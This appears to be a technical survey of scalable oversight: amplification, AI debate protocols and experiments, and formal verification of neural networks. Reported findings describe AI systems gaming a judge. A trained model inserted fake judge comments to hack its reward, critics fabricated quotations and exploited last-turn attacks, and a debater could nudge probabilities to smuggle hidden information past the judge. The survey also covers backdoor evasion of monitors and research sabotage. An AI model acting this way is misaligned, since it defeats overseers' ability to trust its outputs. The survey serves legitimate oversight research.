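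"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" doesn't analyse stronger Guards, on the grounds that oversight is unnecessary if a trusted Guard is already stronger than the system it checks (the Houdini). But the same formula can be applied to iterated amplification, where the team should be stronger than its successor. In a game that favours neither side, a Guard rated 400 Elo points above the Houdini still loses one game in 11. If each round had that failure rate, the chance of ten independent rounds all succeeding would be only 39 percent. A lead of about 800 points would let the Guard win 99 percent of games and raise the chance of ten successes to 90 percent.

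Greater general ability doesn't always produce such a lead. It would help a judge in Debate but add little to a Guard's rating in Backdoor Code. A weaker Houdini does worse there mainly because it writes fewer working backdoors. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker ones. An overseer much stronger than its successor may therefore see fewer successful flaws but find each one no easier to spot.

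### Can small steps produce a new idea?

Suppose every member of a team works for only one day, starts out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. However many members pass notes to one another, they might never invent a method that depends on calculus. Or they might invent one by following instructions that none of them understands, as a roomful of clerks could carry out a computer program by hand. In that case, the clerks' honesty wouldn't show that the program was harmless, because none of them would know what it was for.

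Christiano agrees that well-meaning members can carry out a harmful plan without knowing it. In his argument for amplification, he hopes to start with weak models that aren't pursuing harmful goals and combine them without introducing such goals. He does not assume that a team is trustworthy whenever its members are. The method of combining the models therefore needs its own certificate, and it remains uncertain how much a team can achieve when limited to methods that introduce no harmful goals.

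The 2018 paper gives a more optimistic view of what teams can achieve. Organisations often do things that no individual could, and copies of a model have some advantages over employees, since they can work one after another and have no careers to protect. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because even a 10 percent improvement over a single copy gives the successor something to learn. These are good reasons to expect progress on many tasks, but they don't show that every discovery can be divided into steps that the team's members understand.

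Christiano and colleagues also point out that the successor need not follow the team's steps. It learns only from the final answers, so it may learn to solve the whole problem at once. This could lead to insights that the team never had, but the team would then have checked reasoning that the successor did not use.

Recursive reward modelling leaves more room for new ideas, because people can often follow a proof they would never have found. A successor could earn a high score for an unexpected idea if the team recognised its value. But the team might give no credit to an idea it couldn't follow, even with help, and might give a high score to a mistake that looked brilliant.

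## What can debate certify when redoing the work costs too much?

A verifier that can repeat a computation can check it by comparing the results. But the computation may be too long to repeat, or may depend on thousands of judgements that only a person can make, such as whether each letter in a company's files breaks a law. Debate is meant for these cases. Two AI systems argue about a claim, and a judge decides between them after checking a small part of the work. The judge can be a person or a model weaker than the debaters.

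Suppose one AI system, the prover, reports the sum of 1,048,576 payments in a company's accounts. A second system, the critic, says the total is wrong. The prover must then state the sum of the first half of the payments and the sum of the second half. These must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong. The critic picks one to dispute, and the prover splits it again. Because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, a single payment remains after 20 rounds. The judge looks it up, and the prover loses if the stated amount is wrong. The judge has done 20 additions and one lookup instead of more than a million additions.

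A prover whose sums are all correct can't lose, whichever halves the critic picks. But the judge will catch a wrong total only if the critic finds a wrong half and points to it every time. If both debaters have made the same mistake or are cooperating, the judge can't detect the error. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* calls relying on such a critic a strong assumption, since it amounts to having one of the two powerful systems on the verifier's side.

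### What perfect debaters could prove

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to play a debate game against copies of themselves. The systems take turns making short statements, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. Some answers are hard for a person to judge directly. If a system recommends Alaska for a holiday, for example, a person can't easily tell whether anywhere else would be better. OpenAI hoped that the debaters would argue about simpler and simpler facts until they reached one that the person could judge.

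In theory, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the large class that interactive proofs also cover. For example, if the question is which player can force a win in Hex, the debaters can play the game out, and the judge only has to see who won.

Interactive proofs manage this with a single prover, but the classic ones translate the whole computation into algebra, which requires a description of every step. Nobody can describe a person's judgement in this way, so theorists represent it as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings are hidden. A second prover is useful here because the result of Irving and colleagues still holds for computations that consult an oracle, whereas the classic results on interactive proofs do not.

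Human time is limited, so *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how many bits of the debate's transcript a judge has to inspect. The judge needs very few, even for complex tasks. But the Hex example works only if both debaters play perfectly, which may take more computing power than any real system has.

### Debaters with limited computing power

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which both the judge and an honest debater need only a feasible amount of computing. In its simplest form, the prover writes out every step of a computation, the critic points to a wrong one, and the judge checks that step.

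*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a version of debate for steps that require human judgement. People may disagree, so the prover states a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that a person would answer yes. Each debater then picks a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so that neither debater controls the result. If the result is at most 0.7, they record a yes and move to the next step. The critic can stop at any step to dispute the probability, and the judge then collects many answers to that question. If the critic never objects, the last recorded answer decides the debate. A prover with a true claim can win at least two-thirds of the time, whatever the critic does.

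The result assumes that errors of up to δ in the probabilities at every step change the chance of a final yes by at most Kδ. The number of human answers the judge needs then grows with K² but not with the number of steps. However, even when K is 1, the judge needs more than 10 million answers to the disputed question under the published formula. The result therefore shows how the number of answers grows, but nobody could use the protocol with these constants.

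The debaters also have to carry out the whole computation. Suppose a claim rests on 99 others, each of those rests on 99 more, and so on for five levels. The bottom level would have about 9.5 billion claims. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that doubly-efficient debate would leave the judge only one question to answer, but the debaters would still have to work through all the others.

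### When nobody can find the mistake

A debate could avoid most of this work by following a single branch, as in the accounts example. There the critic can find the wrong half by adding up the payments. On other questions, the critic may know that an argument is wrong but not where the error is.

Suppose the prover claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so the critic knows the claim is false. The prover argues that the number has no factor between 2 and its square root, and splits this into one claim about the lower half of the range and another about the upper half. To say which is false, the critic would have to find the factor, which may take far more computing power than either debater has. Narrowing the range to a single number would take about 1,000 halvings.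 A critic that guessed each time would have about a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of reaching the factor, so it would almost certainly lose despite being right.

Here the critic could present its quick test instead, but it may have no such shortcut on other questions. Beth Barnes described this difficulty in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can easily produce a flawed argument that an equally capable opponent cannot easily refute, even when neither debater knows where the flaw is.

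In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy. The critic estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true instead of having to locate the flaw, and the prover can challenge an estimate it considers wrong. If neither debater knows where the flaw is, the prover can't gain by challenging particular estimates. The method requires stable arguments, meaning that small errors in the parts don't overturn the conclusion. Its guarantee also holds only on average. Debaters trained to win as often as possible should end up honest on all but a small fraction of questions, so a particular answer may still be wrong.

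### How fragile is the argument?

Li and colleagues' protocol covers the same kind of stable argument but gives a guarantee for each question. Suppose an AI system wrote a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption, and the judge would accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject supported it. The prover says 66 do. If the true number is 49 or fewer, the prover has mislabelled at least 17 of those 66. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random will therefore find a false label more than a quarter of the time, without knowing which labels are false.

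Now suppose the prover says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single false label could reverse the majority, and checking one at random might find it only once in 50 tries. Under the protocol, the prover loses if the critic shows that an argument is too sensitive to such errors.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Each part of the argument gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights must add up to at least 1 in every set of parts whose reversal would change the conclusion. The smallest possible total weight is ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The critic picks each part with a probability proportional to its weight. Any set of errors that makes the conclusion wrong has a weight of at least 1 out of ρ, so the critic finds an error with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

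The prover must then defend the chosen label with a further argument, and so on for d levels, until a person can judge the remaining claim directly. A prover that is right and honest never loses, while a false conclusion leads to a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ at most 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so 293 debates will expose a false conclusion with at least 99 percent probability. Each debate uses one human judgement, whereas checking every claim at the bottom would take 970,299.

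Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can manage with far fewer than ρᵈ judgements. In the accounts example, both halves must be right, so ρ is 2, and 20 levels give 2²⁰, or about a million. Picking halves at random would therefore be no better than checking every payment. The short debate works only because the critic has already read all the payments. In the prime example, ρ is also 2, but there are about 1,000 levels and the critic has no such knowledge. The protocol is therefore most useful for conclusions with plenty of spare support, unlike a proof in which all 1,000 steps must be right, where ρ is 1,000.

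### One system that the verifier can rewind

The second debater can also be unnecessary when a computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers change. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers such computations. Suppose an AI system makes a million judgements about a company's records, and changing up to 1 percent of them would not affect its conclusion. If the system followed the agreed calculation but its conclusion is wrong, more than 10,000 of the judgements must be wrong, and checking 459 at random gives at least a 99 percent chance of finding one.

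The system must commit to its million answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could give good answers to the questions that are checked and hide the bad ones. It must also show that it calculated the conclusion correctly from those answers. The protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* handle both problems without an honest opponent, but the verifier has to do much more work than in a debate.

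Guan, Kalai, Rothblum and Xi reduce this work in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. The verifier saves the model's state just after the model prepares its answers and a record of its calculation. It asks about one item, restores the saved state, and asks about another. The model has no memory of the earlier question, so it can't adjust its answers to fit together. The guarantee holds even if the model has unlimited computing power, but not if it can save information in storage that the verifier doesn't rewind.

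In a small test, a program that classifies handwritten digits took the place of human judgement. The largest computation called this program 67 million times. The verifier typically needed only about 76 calls to check the result, and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting it if it was wrong. But checking was faster than repeating the computation only when the computation made more than about seven million calls.

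*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) extends robust checking to computations that keep growing, letting the prover update a short proof as it goes. The proof needs no exchange of messages but relies on a cryptographic assumption.

For all these single-prover methods, the verifier must be able to specify the computation, even if it is too weak to carry it out. *How to Avoid Debate* lists the case where the verifier can't specify it as an open problem. People often want AI systems to do things that nobody can write down as a procedure, and researchers don't yet know which realistic tasks are robust enough.

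### Checking work without seeing private data

An employer may want to confirm that an AI system was right to declare an employee fit to work at heights, but shouldn't see the employee's medical records. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) show that no method can provide such proofs for every computation that consults an oracle, even if the verifier has time to repeat the computation.

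The argument resembles a case from drug discovery. A company says it has a secret molecule that passes every laboratory test. A prospective partner can have molecules tested too, but only by submitting their structures. If the partner never submits the secret structure, a company without a successful molecule could pick a structure at random, make up its test results and otherwise behave exactly like an honest company. The partner can tell the two companies apart only by learning the secret structure and having it tested.

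Debate doesn't solve this problem. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest debater knows it, the impossibility result still applies.

Chiesa and colleagues suggest that the laboratory digitally sign its results. The company can then prove that it holds signed passes for some molecule without revealing which one. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, this works for every computation that consults an oracle. It doesn't require an honest opponent or a robust computation, but the partner has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to keep its signing key secret.

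### A right verdict with a slanted argument

A debater can argue for the truth and still use the debate for another purpose. Suppose two systems debate whether a drug works, and the one that is right has 50 sound studies to choose from. It could cite the ones that also make a rival company look careless. The judge would reach the right verdict but might form an unfair view of that company.

Holland, Zhu and Xue analyse a simple version of this in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge has to tolerate small errors in the prover's probabilities. When K is 1, an error of less than 1/600 can pass. A prover could nudge each probability up or down to convey information unrelated to the question. Each nudge reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of steps, while the prover's chance of winning hardly changes.

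As a partial remedy, the critic could also look for small errors that persist over many steps. This would give the judge more work and limit only the kind of steering that Holland and colleagues studied. It would not stop a debater from choosing which true studies to cite.

### Does debate help real judges?

In several early experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Debate helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. But Zachary Kenton and others found in 2024 that debate helped much less consistently when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.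 Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting the right passages.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested judges that could see the whole problem. A prover answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In consultancy, the usual baseline, the prover defended its answer without an opponent. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer. The last column of the table shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's score, out of 100. The score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones.

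| Debater | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

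A critic's big lead over its judge in solving problems wasn't enough to make debate help. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more problems than its judge but didn't help it, whereas Qwen3.5-122B led its judge by less than 9 points and helped a lot. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

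When debate helped, it mainly made the judge less likely to accept wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit.

Debate also helps human judges, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In several experiments, 507 people chose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, before and after reading an argument written by Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, while consultancy left it at about 50 percent. Initial accuracy was low partly because about half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

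Combining the participants' verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion among them after the debate added nothing. When models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

### Training models to win debates

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models, and researchers have recently begun to test it on capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, using the weaker Flash Lite as a judge that never saw the correct answers. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments into its answers that appeared to come from the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of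 its answers contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge remained about as good at recognising right answers, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 percent. The peak was 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. Staying near the peak matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

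These benefits depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length, which impressed the judge. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar problem. Critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and some called a solution correct, then attacked it in their final turn, when the prover could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the provers' solutions continued to improve.

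Having a critic may matter more than training it. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* simulated training by generating many answers and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic usually made the selected answers more accurate, but selecting better critiques made no clear difference. The simulation used only a few dozen questions, so it could have missed a small effect.

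### What does a stronger judge gain?

A judge that can already recognise right answers gains little from debate. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, debate worked better than consultancy when the judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, it could recognise right answers almost perfectly from the start, and the two methods gave similar results. Critics still learned to exploit the stronger judge, but more slowly.

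Extra rounds of debate can partly make up for a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, Flash Lite, by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Adding a rebuttal from the prover then brought the trained model's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and a single critique. The rebuttal did not help when the judge was normal.

Giving a judge a limited ability to check facts can make oversight worse. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* found this in an experiment where models debated questions about fictional worlds and the judge could ask a fixed number of yes-or-no questions about the facts.

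The theory also assumes that the judge is usually right about simple claims. Voudouris warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. A jury can help if its members have different blind spots. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a rule under which a claim wins only if its supporting argument would survive errors in a small share, ε, of the human judgements. A commenter asks how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers, which is a serious difficulty because the guarantee depends on ε.

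### What lasts when the debaters change?

If the judge finds that a payment in the accounts differs from the prover's figure, the prover's argument stays refuted no matter how developers later retrain the debaters. An acceptance also survives retraining, but its reliability depends on how good the critic was at the time. If developers discover that the critic missed a certain kind of error, they can have the old answer debated again with a better critic.

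Verdicts on new answers depend on the current models. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing, before deployment, whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Developers would need to repeat this test after changing either model. The guarantee from rewinding holds regardless of how the model was trained, but it would fail if the model had a tool that could store notes elsewhere.

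The claim that debate has made a model honest would need a procedure certificate, because the claim covers answers that nobody has debated. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how to argue this about an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research with false results. The company would have to show that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest during use, and that the company can tolerate occasional errors. To keep the system honest, the company would continue training it by debate while using it.

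Learning to debate well may not make a system honest. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that training may never find a winning honest strategy, even if one exists. They construct cases in which opposing debaters can't learn the right answers but cooperating debaters can, after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that, in some cases, k wrong verdicts can raise the number of mistakes a learner makes from at most d to a number proportional to d × k.

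A model may also be truthful in one role and not in another. Kenton and colleagues used one model as both prover and critic. With the weakened judge and no rebuttal, its solutions improved, but as a critic it routinely made up quotations from the solutions it was attacking. Accurate answers from the prover are therefore poor evidence that the model is honest in general.

If the company in the safety case compressed its system, or retrained it without debate for a different job, it would have to show again that the system debates well and answers honestly.

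## Can a neural network be proved safe, and does the proof survive changed weights?

Evidence from a model's past answers has to be collected again whenever developers retrain or compress the model. A proof about the network itself might last longer and could cover inputs that nobody has tried. Such a proof is conceivable because a neural network is a fixed calculation. Each unit in its layers multiplies its inputs by learned weights, sums the results and a constant, and applies a simple function. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged.

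### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

For example, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever labels a prime number composite. Given any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then outputs "composite", whatever number it receives. The new program labels every prime composite if P stops, and outputs nothing if P never stops. An algorithm that could decide whether the new program ever mislabels a prime could therefore also decide whether P stops, which no algorithm can do for every P.

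The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program. Ordinary neural networks are also much simpler than programs in general, because they always stop after a fixed number of operations. For a ReLU network, there is an algorithm that always works. Each unit either outputs 0 or passes its input on, and the algorithm goes through every combination of these two behaviors across the units. For each combination, the network becomes a linear function, which standard methods can check over a whole range of inputs.

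Neural networks are hard to verify because their units can be on or off in so many combinations. A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Exact verification is NP-hard (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*), so a method that is fast on every network probably doesn't exist. Cryptographic results also show that some hidden behaviours cannot be found by any efficient inspection.

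### Pushing an interval through a network

Verification tools avoid most of the combinations by calculating with ranges of numbers. Suppose a network reads a sensor value x and chooses between "stop" and "go", and we want to prove that it chooses "stop" for every x from 0 to 2. It has two ReLU units:

a = max(0, x − 1) and b = max(0, 1 − x).

The score for "stop", the right answer, is always 1.3, and the score for "go" is a + b. The margin is the first score minus the second, or 1.3 − a − b. We need to show that it is always above 0.

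Bound propagation passes the whole input range through the network at once. As x goes from 0 to 2, x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so a lies between 0 and 1. The same reasoning gives the same range for b. Their sum is at most 2, so the margin is at least −0.7.

This neither proves nor disproves the property. The margin could be −0.7 only if a and b were both 1, which can't happen because a is 1 only when x is 2 and b is 1 only when x is 0. The calculation included this impossible case because it lost the connection between the two units.

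Branching recovers it by splitting the problem according to whether a unit is on. If x is between 1 and 2, then b is 0 and a is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.3. If x is between 0 and 1, then a is 0 and b is at most 1, and the margin is again at least 0.3. These cases cover the whole range, so we have proved the property for infinitely many inputs, with a certified margin of 0.30. In a larger network, the tool keeps splitting the cases it can't settle until it has proved them all or found a real counterexample.

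Better bounds can make branching unnecessary. A tool can bound each unit by a straight line instead of a fixed number. Over this range, a is at most x/2 and b is at most 1 − x/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so a + b is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0.3.

### What the tools can prove

Researchers compare these tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool scores points for a proof or a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on five of the 24 sets of questions.

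| Task | Parameters in each network | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifying images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying images with VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifying images with small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

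The collision-avoidance networks, known as ACAS Xu, have 300 ReLU units each. A typical property to verify is that the network never gives a certain piece of advice when another aircraft is in a certain range of positions. Early verifiers took from seconds to days to check such a property, and some runs never finished. The tools were now allowed less than two minutes for each.

Most of the image questions were about robustness, which means the network's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by up to 1/255. Other questions in the competition were about whether a controller keeps a drone stable, or whether predicted settings for a power grid stay within safe limits.

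The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winner settled every question about it. Some of the VGG16 questions allowed changes to only one pixel, whereas the transformer questions allowed changes to the whole image. Transformers also use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the designers had removed the easiest transformer questions.

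In the sentence task, a language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network then classified. The proofs cover only the small network, not the language model. The tools checked boxes, each drawn around the lists for several versions of one sentence, so some of the counterexamples may be lists that no actual sentence would produce.

### Can we trust the word "proved"?

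Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a tool reports a proof, the competition's organisers usually have to accept it without checking. One of their long-term goals is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. It received full points because nobody produced a counterexample. But the test's designers had removed most questions with counterexamples, and they warn that this version may fail to expose unsound tools. On other tasks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's results as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. Without checkable proofs, we can't tell how many of the 200 results are right.

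The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a tool its developers built with Claude Code in two months. It settled 3,108 questions without a penalty. That is good evidence that it is reliable, but someone who doesn't trust AI-written code would still want a proof to check.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each operation, and different software may round differently. Ladner and colleagues therefore fixed the software versions used to test counterexamples. In a borderline case, moving a network to another machine could change its answer even if every weight stayed the same.

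### Certifying how a transformer computes

Large language models are much harder to verify, because they are far bigger than most of the networks in the competition and nobody has a formula for a property such as "gives honest advice". Some researchers have instead tried to certify an account of how a transformer computes its outputs. They build on mechanistic interpretability, which aims to work out the algorithm that a trained network uses.

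In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list and proved a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all possible lists. One way to prove such a bound is to run the model on every list. With 64 possible numbers and four places, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists, and each extra place multiplies the total by 64.

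A compact proof uses an explanation of how the model works to reduce the computation needed. For example, a model might pick the largest number in a list by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying the one that receives the most. If the weights confirm this pattern, one calculation can cover many lists at once. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that more faithful explanations gave better bounds. The main obstacle was the many small effects that no explanation covered, because a proof has to allow for all of them adding to the error, even if they usually cancel out.

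The same strategies produced certificates for 151 models trained from different random starting weights. Each model needed a new calculation, so the certificates didn't carry over from one model to another.

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) describes a looser kind of certificate for language models with up to about 3 billion parameters. A transformer processes text in a series of blocks. BlockCert makes an explicit copy of a block, runs the copy and the original on recorded prompts, and saves the differences in a file. The file also contains cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and other data, so anyone who has the weights and data can repeat the measurements.

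For large models, a block typically counted as certified if the copy's output was very close to the original's on at least 94 percent of the tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. It also had to pass a similar test of its effect on the model's predictions. One experiment with GPT-2 small used only two prompts. The certificate covers only the recorded prompts, and even on those, up to 6 percent of the tokens could fall outside the limit.

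The copies in these experiments also had the same structure and weights as the originals, so the differences came only from running the calculation with different code. The experiments therefore show that someone can reproduce and document a block's behaviour, but they don't provide a simpler explanation of what the block does.

Andric also proved a theorem in Lean about combining blocks. Suppose each copied block i differs from the original by at most εᵢ on every input, and block i can enlarge a difference in its input by a factor of at most Lᵢ. The final outputs then differ by at most the sum of each εᵢ multiplied by the factors of all later blocks. With three blocks, errors of 0.01 and factors of 2, the total is

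0.01 × 4 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.01 = 0.07.

With ten such blocks, the limit grows to 10.23, which would be useless for most purposes. The theorem also requires error limits that hold for every input, but the certificates only record errors on particular prompts. Andric therefore presents the certificates as evidence about those prompts, not as a guarantee for the whole model.

If developers retrain the model, its weights no longer match the fingerprints. Users can then tell that the certificate is out of date, but not whether the new model behaves differently.

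### How large a margin survives a change

For a property with a certified margin, there is a simple way to tell whether a change is small enough. Let s be the score for the right answer and r the score for a rival. Suppose that changing the weights moves each score by at most t, for every input the certificate covers. In the worst case, the right score falls by t and the rival score rises by t. The new scores s′ and r′ therefore satisfy

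s′ − r′ ≥ (s − t) − (r + t) = (s − r) − 2t.

If the certified margin is above 2t, the right answer still wins everywhere.

The stop-or-go network has a certified margin of 0.30, so if t is 0.10, at least 0.10 of the margin remains. For example, compression might lower the "stop" score from 1.3 to 1.2 and change the "go" score from a + b to 1.1a + 0.9b. Neither score moves by more than 0.10 over the range. The worst case is x = 2, where the "stop" score is 1.2 and the "go" score is 1.1, so the network still chooses "stop".

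If t is 0.20, the rule gives a lower limit of −0.10, so the old certificate no longer guarantees the answer. The "stop" score could fall to 1.1 and the "go" score could become 1.2a + 0.8b. At x = 2, the "go" score would then be higher, at 1.2 compared with 1.1. A change of the same size could also increase the smallest margin to 0.70, if the "stop" score rose to 1.5 and the "go" score fell to 0.8a + 0.8b. The owner of the changed network would have to verify it again to find out whether the answer still holds.

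The value of t must hold for every input in the range, so comparing the old and new networks on 10,000 examples isn't enough. Andric's theorem could supply this value if someone proved its assumptions. In the example with three blocks, the outputs differ by at most 0.07, so a margin above 0.14 would survive. With ten blocks, the margin would have to be above 20.46. The rule is therefore most useful for small changes, or for changes near the end of a network, where few later layers can enlarge them.

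### Reusing the earlier search

When a change is too large for the margin rule, the old proof can still reduce the computation needed for a new one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called IVAN that saves the splits from the first verification as a tree. The original problem is at the root, each split creates two branches, and the cases the verifier proved are at the ends. After the weights change, IVAN starts from those cases instead of the root.

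In the stop-or-go network, verification from scratch takes three bound calculations, one for the whole range and one for each half. The whole-range calculation fails, and IVAN would skip it. In an example from the paper with four ReLU units, verification from scratch takes nine calculations, and starting from the old final cases takes five. IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bounds the first time, which reduces the number to three.

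The old tree can't lead to a false proof, because its final cases always cover the whole original problem and IVAN calculates new bounds for each of them with the new weights. If a case fails, IVAN splits it further, so a badly chosen tree only wastes time. Like proof repair for ordinary programs, IVAN uses the old proof to help produce a new one.

Ugare and colleagues also prove when the old tree needs no further splits, for changes to the weights of the last layer. Let δ be the size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. The old tree is enough if

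δ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ × η).

LB is the lower bound from the old proof, which is 0.30 for the stop-or-go network. C lists the coefficients of the scores in the margin, here 1 and −1, so its length, ‖C‖, is √2. η is the greatest length of the list of values that enters the last layer. It is 1 here because a and b are never both above 0. The limit is 0.30/√2, or about 0.21.

The approach works for any change that keeps the same arrangement of units, such as fine-tuning, rounding the weights, or pruning, which sets some weights to zero. In the main experiments, the researchers rounded weights to 16 or 8 bits to make networks smaller and faster. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu networks. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speedup, because pruning the tree reduced it from 345 nodes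 to 28.

The gains were usually smaller after rounding to 8 bits, which changes the weights more than rounding to 16 bits does. On one digit classifier, IVAN was 4.4 times as fast at 16 bits and 2.0 times as fast at 8 bits. Reusing the old tree without removing bad splits made verifying another network about a third slower. IVAN was slightly slower on many easy problems, but these took so little time that the slowdown hardly mattered.

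### Retraining without losing the proof

Developers can also restrict how they change the weights so that the proof continues to hold. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) proposes a way to do this for networks that developers keep retraining on new data. Ordinary retraining often makes a network forget what it learned earlier, and can make it lose verified properties in the same way.

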